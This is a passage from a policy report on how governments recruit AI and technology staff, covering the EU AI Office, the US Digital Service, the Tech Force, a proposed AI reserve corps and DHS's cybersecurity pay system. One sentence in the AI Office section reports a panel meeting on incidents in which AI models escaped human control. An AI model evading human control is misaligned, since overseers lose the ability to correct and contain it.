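Parliament returned to staffing when it amended the AI Act in 2026. The amendments, known as the AI omnibus, give the office sole authority over AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and over AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Because this added to the office's work, members asked for adequate money and equipment and enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). But they made the request "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guaranteed no posts. The office had planned in November 2025 to hire 53 more people,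 partly to centralise enforcement (MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The whole AI Office employed fewer people than that in July 2026.

### Two long vacancies

When the office opened in mid-2024, it had named all its leaders except the head of AI Safety and the scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission did not expect to announce these two appointments before the summer. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, would head the safety unit. He did not take the post, which stayed vacant until December 2025.

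The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, as head of AI safety (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The UK institute and the US centre had given comparable jobs to former lab researchers within about a year of their founding. A policy specialist is a reasonable choice to run a unit that must build legal cases, but is less likely than a former lab researcher to attract researchers by reputation.

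The search for a scientific adviser took longer. MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* that the Commission first looked among its own officials. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist. They also warned that the office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified adviser, who would influence its hiring.

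The Commission advertised the post of lead scientific adviser in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. It still had nobody in May 2025, and Kroet reported that it would prefer a European. In August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Italian professor at Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Abate researches verification, which uses mathematics to check that systems, including those with an element of chance, will behave as intended (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). This work is relevant to testing AI, but it is a different background from years of training models at a lab.

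Because of the delay, the office prepared for enforcement without the person who was supposed to lead its scientific work. It developed the Code of Practice during the vacancy, relying on 13 outside experts and comments from about 1,000 participants. The code missed its 2 May 2025 deadline, but an official blamed requests for longer consultation, and there is no evidence that a scientific adviser would have sped it up.

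The prediction about recruitment was only partly right. The safety unit hired well-qualified researchers before it had a head, and had nearly 40 staff when Abate's appointment was announced. The staff numbers are not enough to tell whether it would have hired more people, or kept some who left, with a respected scientist in charge. In the meantime, the office also lost an experienced leader, its deputy director Kilian Gross, whom the Commission named in November 2025 to run another directorate (MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025)).

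### Early recruits and departures

The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, an American policy research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. The office recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024. These people accepted EU pay, a Brussels location and a slow hiring process, so none of these deters every candidate.

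Keeping such recruits may be harder. Transformer found public LinkedIn posts showing that at least two members of the office had moved to the UK institute in 2025. Two departures are too few to establish a trend, and it is unclear from the posts whether pay was the reason. But the nationality rules make it easier to move to the UK institute than from it. The institute can hire almost any EU engineer for a technical job, while British engineers without a second passport cannot respond to the AI Office's call for applicants.

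### Why recruitment has been slow

Pay is the usual explanation for the slow recruitment. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with those for AI expertise. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, added that rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from companies. Pay probably explains why the office has few people from frontier labs, but it explains less about the adviser's post, for which dozens of people applied on the terms offered. The Commission may, however, have found few of them suitable.

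Some potential recruits took other jobs while they waited for the office to hire them, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He gave no numbers, and his organisation wants a stronger office, but his account fits a process in which applicants may wait months for a vacancy. Hiring speed is easier to change than pay. The office could test candidates before vacancies arise and tell them when to expect an answer.

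The citizenship rule shrinks the pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that very few AI experts had a European nationality, and that many of those in demand had moved to the United States. The rule would have excluded Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's American chief scientist. The office can still recruit EU citizens who work elsewhere, as Abate's appointment shows, but only if they are willing to return.

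EU law is less strict than the call suggests. The Commission has said that EU institutions may employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions. But when it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist in 2023, she withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from French President Macron. Officials who remember this may well avoid proposing an American to judge American AI companies. Recruiters also feel pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, although Baneth thought this pressure was political and that there was no formal quota.

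The office avoids part of the nationality problem by using outside advisers. It can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The European Commission's published list of members includes Abate and at least one person from outside the EU, the Egyptian researcher Sahar Abdelnabi. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which AI models had escaped human control. The panel's experts can help with an evaluation, but they do not replace staff who follow a company's models from week to week.

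Location matters too, though probably less. According to Pal, many European specialists prefer London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona to Brussels. The office could open a small branch in one of those cities, as the US centre has done in San Francisco. That would help most in recruiting people who do not want to leave their families or research groups for a one-year contract.

The budget limits how many people the office can hire. The office had €46.5 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, while the British taskforce started with £100 million. The EU could easily afford 40 recruits on the highest salary Transformer found, which would cost about €4 million a year before overheads, or 0.002% of the EU's €199.7 billion budget for 2027. But every part of the Commission wants more staff, and governments and Parliament negotiate the total each year.

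The AI Office's recruitment problems have more than one cause. The budget limits the number of posts, while pay and nationality rules reduce the number of experienced lab researchers who could fill them. The two leadership vacancies look more like a failure of the selection process, since the Commission controlled both appointments and had plenty of applicants for one of them, but still took at least a year and a half to decide. The UK institute pays more, hires faster, accepts more nationalities and is based in London, so comparing it with the AI Office cannot show which of these differences matters most.

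### The Commission's view and the appeal of real powers

The Commission disputes that the office is unprepared and says it had the necessary structures and skills in place before August 2026. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos, supports the Commission's work. The Commission also plans to talk with companies first and use its formal powers when that fails, which requires fewer people than a series of investigations.

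Critics want more forceful enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

Enforcement powers could also help the office recruit. In its call, the Commission tells candidates that the office deals directly with frontier AI companies, orders them to correct problems and imposes fines. If a researcher in Brussels found a dangerous flaw, it could lead to a recall, which the UK institute cannot order. Some people would accept lower pay to have that effect. In the earlier formula, the powers raise M, the value a candidate places on the mission.

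The UK institute is evidence against this argument, since it hired more than 100 technical staff without any such powers. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the AI Office could not use its powers until August 2026, so people who joined or left before then decided without seeing them used. The July 2026 call is the first real test, and the number and quality of its applicants would be better evidence than any of the earlier hiring.

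Much will also depend on whether recruits get to use the powers. The Commission prefers dialogue, and President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. Cases also take time. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act in 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A specialist on a one-year contract could therefore leave the AI Office before seeing a case through.

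## Short-term federal service: from the US Digital Service to the Tech Force

The US government has tried for more than a decade to attract engineers from technology companies with short contracts. It asks them to serve for a year or two and then go back, hoping that this "tour of duty" will appeal to people who would never join the civil service for life. The biggest such programme, the Tech Force, set out in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people and had about 500 at work in November 2026. Most of them modernise government software, so the programme competes with ordinary technology companies more than with frontier labs.

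### Hiring for two years

A recruit gives up far less income by serving a two-year term than by spending a whole career on government pay, and the agency gets someone with up-to-date skills. The main drawback is turnover. To keep 1,000 people on two-year terms, the government has to hire 500 replacements every year, and all of them must learn how their agency works before they can change much.

Many of these recruits are hired under Schedule A, a list of federal jobs that agencies can fill without the usual competitive examination because holding one would be impracticable. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can add new categories to the list without asking Congress. The Defense Civilian Personnel Advisory Service's *Schedule A Authority for Digital Services Positions* (2015) describes a category that OPM created so that agencies could build teams to improve their online services. Agencies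 could hire at grades GS-11 to GS-15 without advertising the job publicly. Appointments lasted up to a year and could be extended once, for up to another year. If agencies considered more than one candidate, they still had to apply veterans' preference, the legal advantage that former service members have in federal hiring.

Schedule A does not help with pay, because appointees generally get the same General Schedule salaries as everyone else, and it may not help much with speed. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, reports in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that fast-track routes such as Schedule A routinely take three to six months. Its *US Tech Force* puts ordinary competitive hiring at about 100 days. The two figures may not count the same steps, but they suggest that skipping competitive hiring saves little time if vetting and paperwork take as long as before.

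### The US Digital Service

The US Digital Service grew out of the failure of HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance that the Obama administration opened on 1 October 2013. Six people enrolled on the first day. Dozens of contractors had worked on the site, and nobody was clearly responsible for making the parts work together. The White House brought in a small group of outside engineers, including Mikey Dickerson, who took leave from Google. By early December most visitors could use the site.

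In August 2014 the White House made this kind of rescue permanent by creating the US Digital Service, with Dickerson as its first administrator and Haley Van Dyck as his deputy. Jennifer Pahlka, who had founded the non-profit Code for America, helped set it up. The service hired experienced people for limited terms and sent them in small teams to agencies with failing systems.

The US Digital Service's culture came from the HealthCare.gov rescue. In meetings there, Dickerson had the people who knew most about a problem do the talking, whatever their rank, and told anyone who wanted to assign blame to do it somewhere else. Recruits often asked him whether they would have to wear a suit. He took this as a quick way of asking whether officials would listen to engineers or carry on as before.

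To overcome resistance inside agencies, the teams usually began with a "discovery sprint", about two weeks of interviewing staff and users and examining the system, and then took the results straight to the agency's leaders. They also relied on evidence that was hard to dispute. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team filmed a veteran trying and failing to open the online application for health care. Officials had believed the form worked because their own computers had the particular combination of web browser and PDF reader it needed.

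White House backing helped too, since few agency heads wanted to turn away a team the president's office had sent. But the service did not control an agency's budget or staff, and an official who disliked a project could wait for the team's terms to end.

By April 2024 the US Digital Service had more than 200 staff, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). It had attracted senior engineers from large technology companies on government salaries, which is good evidence that mission and culture can make up for some lost pay. But these engineers faced a much smaller pay gap than a frontier AI researcher does in 2026. The service's reputation was strong enough that Eyre (2023), at Vanderbilt University, proposed a US AI Service on the same model.

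LawAI points out that placing a programme in the White House gives it prestige, which helps recruitment, but also leaves it exposed when the president's priorities change.

### DOGE and the closure of 18F

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service. It became the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. In his order, Trump said the purpose was to modernise federal technology to make government more efficient. DOGE went on to cut the federal workforce, help shut down agencies and seek access to sensitive government data.

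In February 2025, 21 of the service's staff resigned together and wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems. Others were fired. By December 2025, about 50 people remained from the earlier service, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025), compared with more than 200 in April 2024.

In March 2025, the administration also closed 18F, a sister unit in the General Services Administration (GSA) that built software for other agencies and advised them on technology. Musk posted on X that the group had been "deleted", and the GSA told staff that it had judged their work non-critical. The Defense Digital Service closed after mass resignations. The Internal Revenue Service lost at least 2,000 technology staff, about a quarter of its IT workforce.

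The government lost more than 16,500 IT workers between Trump's return to office and May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The 500 people the Tech Force had at work in November would replace about 3% of them. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, describes the firing and hiring as a change of priorities, but the public policy scholar Donald Moynihan told Nextgov/FCW that the government needs technologists partly because DOGE drove out talented ones it already had.

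The resignations also show a risk in relying on mission to make up for low pay. The 21 people who resigned together had accepted government salaries to do a particular kind of work, and they left when that work changed. A government that pays well below the market has little besides the work itself to keep such people.

### The AI Talent Surge

Some of the people who lost their jobs in 2025 had joined only months earlier. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI started a recruitment drive called the National AI Talent Surge. Over the next month, applications for AI jobs through the government's technology programmes rose by an average of 288%, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. The US Digital Service attracted 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had relevant AI experience, and hired 23 technologists.

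These figures support the view that many technologists will apply for government jobs despite the pay. But they come from the officials who ran the drive, and they measure interest just after a burst of publicity. The task force also mentions that technology companies were cutting staff in trust and safety, the teams that deal with harmful uses of their products, so some applicants may have been looking for any job in their field.

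By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people and the technology programmes had hired another 22. LawAI puts the total at around 250 by October 2024. The count covered "AI and AI-enabling" staff, including lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as people who build and test models. Probably only a small minority could have evaluated a frontier model.

Many of the new recruits had little job security. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* finds that about a quarter of the government's AI-specific job adverts were posted in 2024 or later. When the mass firings began in February 2025, many of the people hired for these jobs were still on probation, like most staff at the US testing centre. It is unclear how many of the 250 kept their jobs.

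### The Tech Force's offer

OPM announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025. It offers two-year jobs in federal agencies at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, mainly to people early in their careers. The agency that employs each recruit pays the salary from its own budget. Experienced managers from technology companies are meant to lead the teams.

OPM's recruitment pools for the programme are all at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the General Schedule and a very high one for young engineers. Hiring at this grade lets the government offer them a competitive salary without changing the pay scale. It also leaves them little room to rise, but this matters less to someone who plans to leave after two years. The top of the advertised range is close to the federal cap of $197,200. That could well be a raise for an engineer at an ordinary company, but the OpenAI safety job with the $250,000 minimum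 still pays at least $50,000 more, not counting shares.

About 20 companies signed up when the Tech Force launched, including Palantir, Meta, Oracle and xAI. About 30 had soon joined, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and OPM later added nine more, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. The companies offer training and mentoring, nominate employees for temporary government jobs, and agree to consider Tech Force recruits for jobs afterwards. This agreement makes the career benefit, C in the earlier formula, an explicit part of the government's offer.

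OPM screens candidates centrally. Software engineers and data analysts take a technical test run by an outside company, followed by a CV review, a screening interview and a technical interview. The housing department's chief information officer, Eric Sidle, praised the screening and told FedScoop that the candidates were impressive.

### Half the target after eleven months

OPM hoped the first recruits would start as early as March 2026 and all 1,000 would be in place by September, but progress was much slower.

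| Date | Stage of hiring | People at work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Target of about 1,000 announced | None |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than 700 candidates offered to agencies | None |
| 27 May 2026 | About 200 hired | About 10 |
| June 2026 | Not given | About 60 |
| 17 November 2026 | Not given | About 500 |

The figures for June and November come from *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026). The programme added roughly 440 people in those five months, or nearly 90 a month. At that rate it would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2027. Kupor says the programme is "going really well", and OPM insists it will meet its goal.

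The delay occurred even though there was no shortage of applicants. More than 35,000 people had expressed interest by mid-January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Kupor said then that he was worried about supply, not agency demand, and that the IRS would take 1,000 people the next day. But on 2 June, Kupor told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 911 Tech Force candidates had passed the screening and were available to hire immediately. He urged agencies to move quickly and listed what was holding them up: finding interviewers, classifying jobs, confirming funding, starting security checks and setting up new staff.

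Central screening covers only the first half of the hiring process. Agencies then get a shared list of qualified candidates, and each handles its own interviews, offers and vetting. FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, by a former official at the White House budget office, identifies this as the main flaw in the design. In earlier programmes, agencies screened people again because they didn't trust tests they hadn't run. Some managers never heard that a list existed, and others needed several permissions to see it. Candidates dropped off the lists before anyone made them an offer.

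The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which recruited recent graduates on a similar model, had the same problem. In the ten years before it closed in 2025, on average, half its finalists never got a federal job, according to LawAI. Shared lists can work when the White House pushes agencies to use them. Under Biden, seven agencies used them to hire about 5,000 people for infrastructure projects. FAS suggests agencies hold interviews on the same days and let managers make an offer within 48 hours.

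Speeding up security checks takes longer. A clearance typically takes two to six months or more. Agencies can grant interim clearances so that recruits can start before the investigation ends, but they do so inconsistently. In late May the housing department was only starting background checks on its chosen candidates, although Sidle said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could.

Veterans' preference may have slowed hiring too. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that it had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave after the post. FAS agrees that any absolute preference makes shared lists harder to use, and adds that agencies are often unsure how the rules apply to them. Neither source measures how much the preference slows hiring. Many Americans support its purpose,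 so Congress is unlikely to drop it to hire programmers faster.

The Tech Force supports the view that procedure can be a bigger obstacle than pay, at least for general software jobs. Hundreds of qualified people were willing to accept the salary, but the program took months to put them to work.

### Software jobs and AI research

None of the three groups of candidates on OPM's June list had an AI research title.

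| Role | Qualified candidates, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software engineer | 431 |
| Project manager | 271 |
| Data analyst | 209 |

All three belong to the government's general category for IT specialists. Some of the engineers may work with AI every day, for example by connecting a commercial chatbot to an agency's records. The programme's list of projects includes using AI, building applications, modernising data and delivering online services. LawAI notes that testing frontier models is not on the list and recommends adding it, partly because such work could attract better candidates.

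Agencies describe the work in the same way. At an OPM meeting to promote the programme, officials from the Treasury, the Pentagon and the health department presented examples of modernisation projects.

The programme has since split into specialised branches. OPM and NASA launched NASA Force in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed in June with War Force, its own recruitment effort within the Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor plans more branches for individual departments. A similar branch for the US testing centre would be an obvious way to recruit model testers, but the centre would have to pay them from its $10 million budget.

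### Managers who keep their shares

The managers who lead Tech Force teams can take unpaid leave from their companies and return to their old jobs afterwards. They become full-time federal employees but can keep their shares, as well as restricted stock units they have earned but not yet received. These units are promises of shares that a company delivers in stages, often over several years. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved this arrangement.

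For people at technology companies, keeping existing shares could matter more than salary. A manager who keeps them gives up the company's salary (S in the earlier formula) but loses much less of the equity (dE). The terms vary because each company reviews whether it has to suspend stock awards while the employee is away. This uncertainty could put off the most senior candidates, who have the most to lose.

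These managers may favour the companies they expect to return to. Suppose a manager has $1 million of unvested stock in a company that sells software to government. If a large federal contract raised the share price by 5%, the manager would gain $50,000, a third of the lowest Tech Force salary. One contract would hardly change the share price of a company as large as Google, but a manager who expected to return to a job there would still have a reason to please its executives.

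Federal law still bars these managers from working on matters that affect their own finances or an outside employer's. After they leave, criminal law also permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific case or contract they worked on. These rules should keep a manager from Palantir away from a Palantir contract, but they are less useful for general technical decisions. For example, a manager could design an agency's data system around tools that only one company sells without ever taking part in the purchase.

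In comments to Nextgov/FCW, Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules would guard against such conflicts of interest, especially after DOGE had taken over agency systems and obtained data outside the usual procedures. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a related worry about managers who return to their companies after seeing sensitive government data. They could tell their companies what an agency planned to buy or how a competitor's product had performed.

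Kupor's answers about conflicts of interest have changed somewhat. At the launch he said that OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues". In January he joked that "the ethics lawyers hate me when I say this" and predicted that the government could deal with the ethical questions. By April he no longer dismissed the risk, telling Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that government should accept a small, contained risk in return for people with different experience. He also promised that OPM would not let former company employees make purchasing decisions.

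This safeguard is reasonable but applies too late, because the people who write the technical requirements often determine which products can meet them. OPM could also publish each manager's company and project, and keep managers off projects their company is likely to supply. Ian Hogarth, by comparison, gave up his AI shareholdings to chair Britain's taskforce.

In May the Tech Force had only about 15 candidates for manager jobs, and the first was due to start at OPM in June. Strictly requiring them to sell their shares would probably have deterred most of them, since few people would sell stock built up over years for a two-year job.

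### Where people go afterwards

Short-term programmes depend on the promise that government experience will help participants' careers. There is little evidence on whether it does. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed the careers of 27 people who had led AI at federal agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them.

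Greg Barbaccia had worked at Palantir earlier in his career, and in July 2026 he was about to leave his post as federal chief information officer and return there, according to *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026). He had helped to promote the Tech Force, in which Palantir is a partner.

The finding may not apply to young engineers. When the White House told agencies to appoint chief AI officers in 2024, many gave the title to someone who already held a senior post. An earlier list reported by FedScoop included the Commerce Department's chief information officer and the chief technology officer of Veterans Affairs. People that far into a career have less reason to change direction than a 25-year-old. The sample of 27 is also small, and nobody can know what these people would have done without the federal job.

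Someone who returns to the same company may do so in a better job, so their return alone does not show whether federal service helped their career. To estimate C properly, researchers would have to compare the later pay of Tech Force recruits with that of similar candidates whom agencies did not hire. The shared lists would make this fairly easy, since they contain people who passed the same tests. The first recruits will not finish their two years until the spring of 2028.

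The government also has to decide whether it wants short-term staff to stay. LawAI proposes letting people who complete the Tech Force take a permanent federal job without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. It suggests that this right last three years, so that people could work for a company and then return. This would cost almost nothing and would help with turnover, although a permanent job at the same grade would still fall under the pay cap.

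### A reserve of experts for an AI emergency

Two years is still too long for many researchers at frontier labs. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, LawAI considers how the government could bring them in for days or weeks in an emergency, for example if someone stole a frontier model or used one to attack the power grid. Most of those who could help are outside government, and existing hiring routes are too slow or exclude them.

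| Route | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Excludes for-profit companies, including the labs |
| Expert and consultant appointments | Recruits may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A for critical hiring needs | 30 days, with one extension of 30 days |

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would choose experts in advance, complete their security clearances and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their normal jobs until called up in an emergency, when they would become special government employees, a status for people an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days a year. Their companies could keep paying them, which is normally illegal for federal employees, so reservists would not have to take a pay cut.

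Such a reserve would be cheap. At the General Schedule cap, about $760 a day, paying 200 reservists for ten days of training a year would cost about $1.5 million. Their first clearances would add at least $1 million if all of them needed Top Secret. Employing the same 200 people full time at the cap would cost more than $39 million a year, and many would turn down the job at that salary.

Early clearance is the strongest part of the proposal, because a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, which is too long to wait in a crisis. But only US citizens can get one, and the rules on past drug use could exclude some of them. Some lab researchers also told LawAI that they would be less willing to serve under the Department of Homeland Security, one of four possible hosts for the reserve, because of its bureaucracy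 and its other work.

Conflicts of interest are a harder problem. If a lab's model caused the emergency, the lab's own employees would understand the model best. But the criminal law on financial conflicts also applies to special government employees, so they could not work on a case that directly affected their employer without a waiver, and the reserve might have to send its most useful members home. LawAI argues that the danger of undue influence is limited because reservists would do short technical tasks and not make policy. This is less reassuring when the task is to find out whose model failed, since the answer could cost a company billions of dollars. A government could ask reservists from rival labs instead, but the lab might refuse to show them its code.

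Labs may also refuse to release people, because a company whose systems are under attack will want to keep its security researchers. LawAI recognises this and suggests giving reservists legal job protection similar to that of military reservists. This would protect the employee's job but would not make the employer more willing to release them.

The cheaper alternative is to sign contracts in advance with companies and research groups and pay for their experts only when needed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already arranges supplies and services this way. Contractors' staff are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees. This makes them easier to use, but they can still have conflicts, and a lab could end up earning money from the investigation of its own model.

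A reserve would be most useful alongside a permanent team that could judge the outsiders' advice. Someone in government has to know which experts to call, understand what they find and notice when their advice suits their employer. LawAI itself warns that agencies need enough in-house expertise to supervise contractors. The government would have to recruit that permanent team from the same small pool of people, and neither a two-year appointment nor a reserve raises the salary it can offer them.

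## The US cybersecurity service: an attempt to leave the standard pay scale

A common proposal for hiring scarce specialists is to take them off the standard pay scale. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has done this for some of its cybersecurity staff since November 2021, under the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS). CTMS salaries can legally reach almost twice the General Schedule cap. DHS expected to hire about 2,000 people this way but has hired several hundred.

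### Pay for the person instead of the post

Under CTMS, DHS assesses what a candidate can do before assigning a work level with its own salary range, whereas an agency using the General Schedule grades a post and then looks for someone to fill it. CTMS has no grades or steps. DHS tells applicants that it bases the salary ranges on what other employers pay for cybersecurity skills, and it can add a supplement in expensive cities. Employees don't get raises for length of service, but managers consider at least once a year whether an employee's skills and results justify one.

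CTMS candidates take online tests, work through simulated tasks at an assessment centre and answer scenario-based questions in an interview, whereas many federal applications ask candidates to rate their own experience. The regulation, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (eCFR, 2021), also lets DHS accept other proof of skill, such as a patent or peer-reviewed research. DHS counts being a veteran in a candidate's favour at the final selection, but the usual federal rules on veterans' preference do not apply.

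Most employees can earn up to the vice president's salary, roughly $292,000 in 2026. The homeland security secretary can approve salaries of up to 150% of the top Executive Schedule rate, or roughly $380,000, but only for individual employees by name. These appointments last up to three years and can be renewed. Lower work levels have lower ceilings, starting at $164,301, the top General Schedule rate before local supplements. DHS can also offer recruits a signing bonus of up to 20% of salary for agreeing to stay for a set period.

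The $380,000 ceiling is higher than the $350,000 minimum salary, excluding shares, for Anthropic's alignment science post. It is also nearly double the roughly $196,000 that the UK institute pays its Level 7 researchers, including the technical allowance. If a pay cap were the main obstacle to hiring, DHS should have found it easier to hire than the UK institute did.

### Planned and actual hires

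Congress authorised the system in 2014, seven years before it opened. In 2019 the department's inspector general was still urging its personnel chief to assign staff to cybersecurity workforce planning and centralise the work (DHS OIG, *DHS Needs to Improve Cybersecurity Workforce Planning*, 2019). By 2021 lawmakers and witnesses at a House hearing were impatient, according to FCW's *DHS recent hiring sprint shows promise* (2021).

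Hiring was also slow once the system opened. Nextgov/FCW reported the early figures in *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022) and *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, gave Congress the 2024 figures (*Testimony of Eric Hysen*, 2024). A later inspector general's review made the comparison with 2,000, as reported in FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

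| Date | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2022 | 150 offers by the end of September | 4 hired, 17 more in background checks |
| End of September 2022 | 150 offers | 21 hired |
| April 2023 | Not given | About 80 hired |
| May 2024 | Not given | 345 offers, 189 hired |
| Inspector general's later review | About 2,000 hires | Several hundred hired |

The 21 hires in the first fiscal year equal the four people hired by August plus the 17 in background checks, so some of the 21 may have accepted a job but not started it.

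DHS had plenty of applicants, with nearly 25,000 applications by May 2024, about 130 for every person it hired. It had a pool of more than 1,000 candidates who had already completed its assessments, while almost 2,000 cybersecurity jobs across the department were vacant. The pool could not have filled every vacancy, because only three parts of the department were using the system and not every candidate had the right skills. The Tech Force later also had hundreds of screened candidates waiting for agencies to hire them.

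Ordinary hiring routes brought in far more people. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend theirs, hired 516 people in 2022. DHS as a whole hired about 80 through CTMS in the system's first 17 months. The comparison is rough because some of the 516 had jobs outside cybersecurity, but CISA clearly could recruit on a large scale, mostly without the new system.

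### Why hiring was slow

DHS built a complete personnel system, with its own tests, job categories and pay ranges. Hysen told Congress that removing one hiring step or adding a pay grade would not have made the department competitive. He also admitted that the launch took too long and hiring had missed its targets. The UK institute attempted much less. It added an allowance to existing grades and got permission for exceptions to the usual hiring rules, and it had more than 100 technical staff within three years.

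The jobs also did not match the applicants, many of whom were at the start of their careers. In 2022 the system had only about 75 entry-level posts. DHS seems to have adjusted, since by 2024 more than half of its CTMS employees were at the entry or developmental level.

Security clearances caused delays that no pay reform could fix. One CISA specialist, Paula Davis, waited 13 months between her offer letter and her first day, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DGE cuts*. DHS had taken six months to make its first hire under the system (Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024)). No reliable average time to hire is available for comparison. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that DHS improve how it compiles this data.

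The inspector general blamed the department's wider difficulties in hiring cybersecurity, IT and AI staff on inconsistent practices across its agencies, pay gaps with private companies and complex clearance requirements. Poor planning is a less convincing explanation for slow hiring in the later years, because GAO found in January 2025 that DHS fully met 14 of 15 recommended practices for planning its cybersecurity workforce. The next best of the five departments GAO examined met five.

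### A doubtful retention figure

The strongest evidence offered for the system is its retention rate. Hysen told Congress in June 2024 that 94% of recruits stayed for two years, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. But DHS had hired only four people by mid-August 2022, so at most a handful could have completed two years when he testified, too few to produce a rate of 94%. The figure probably included more recent recruits who had not yet left, which would make it higher than a true two-year rate. Hysen himself said that DHS needed more data over a longer period.

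### The 2025 firings

The administration then made it impossible to collect that data under normal conditions. In February 2025 it fired 130 probationary employees at CISA, more than 4% of the agency's staff. CTMS recruits were unusually vulnerable to such firings because they serve three years on probation, even if they have previous federal service, compared with one year in the ordinary competitive service.

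Kelly Shaw was one of the first people to join CISA through CTMS. She had 12 years of government service, a doctorate and at least nine cybersecurity certifications, and ran a programme that detects intrusions into the power grid, pipelines and water systems. The form letter that dismissed her and the others stated that their "ability, knowledge and skills" did not fit the agency's needs, although DHS had tested its CTMS staff on these before hiring them. A former personnel officer told CBS News that close to 99% of CISA's CTMS staff were on probation. CISA had 142 such staff but would not disclose how many it had fired.

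CBS News reported in March that a court had ordered the government to reinstate the fired workers and that CISA had begun contacting them. At first they could not report to work, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. DHS later told some CISA employees to accept immigration-related jobs or face removal, according to FEDagent's *DHS Reassigns More Employees to Immigration-Related Positions*.

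CTMS recruits had therefore accepted less job security along with the chance of higher pay. The same terms could deter AI researchers, who may have to give up lab shares to join. The Pentagon argues that its own separate system for cybersecurity staff, the Cyber Excepted Service, harms morale and recruitment by giving these employees a different probationary period from their colleagues (Federal News Network, *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent*, 2026).

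### Bonuses and the system's status in 2026

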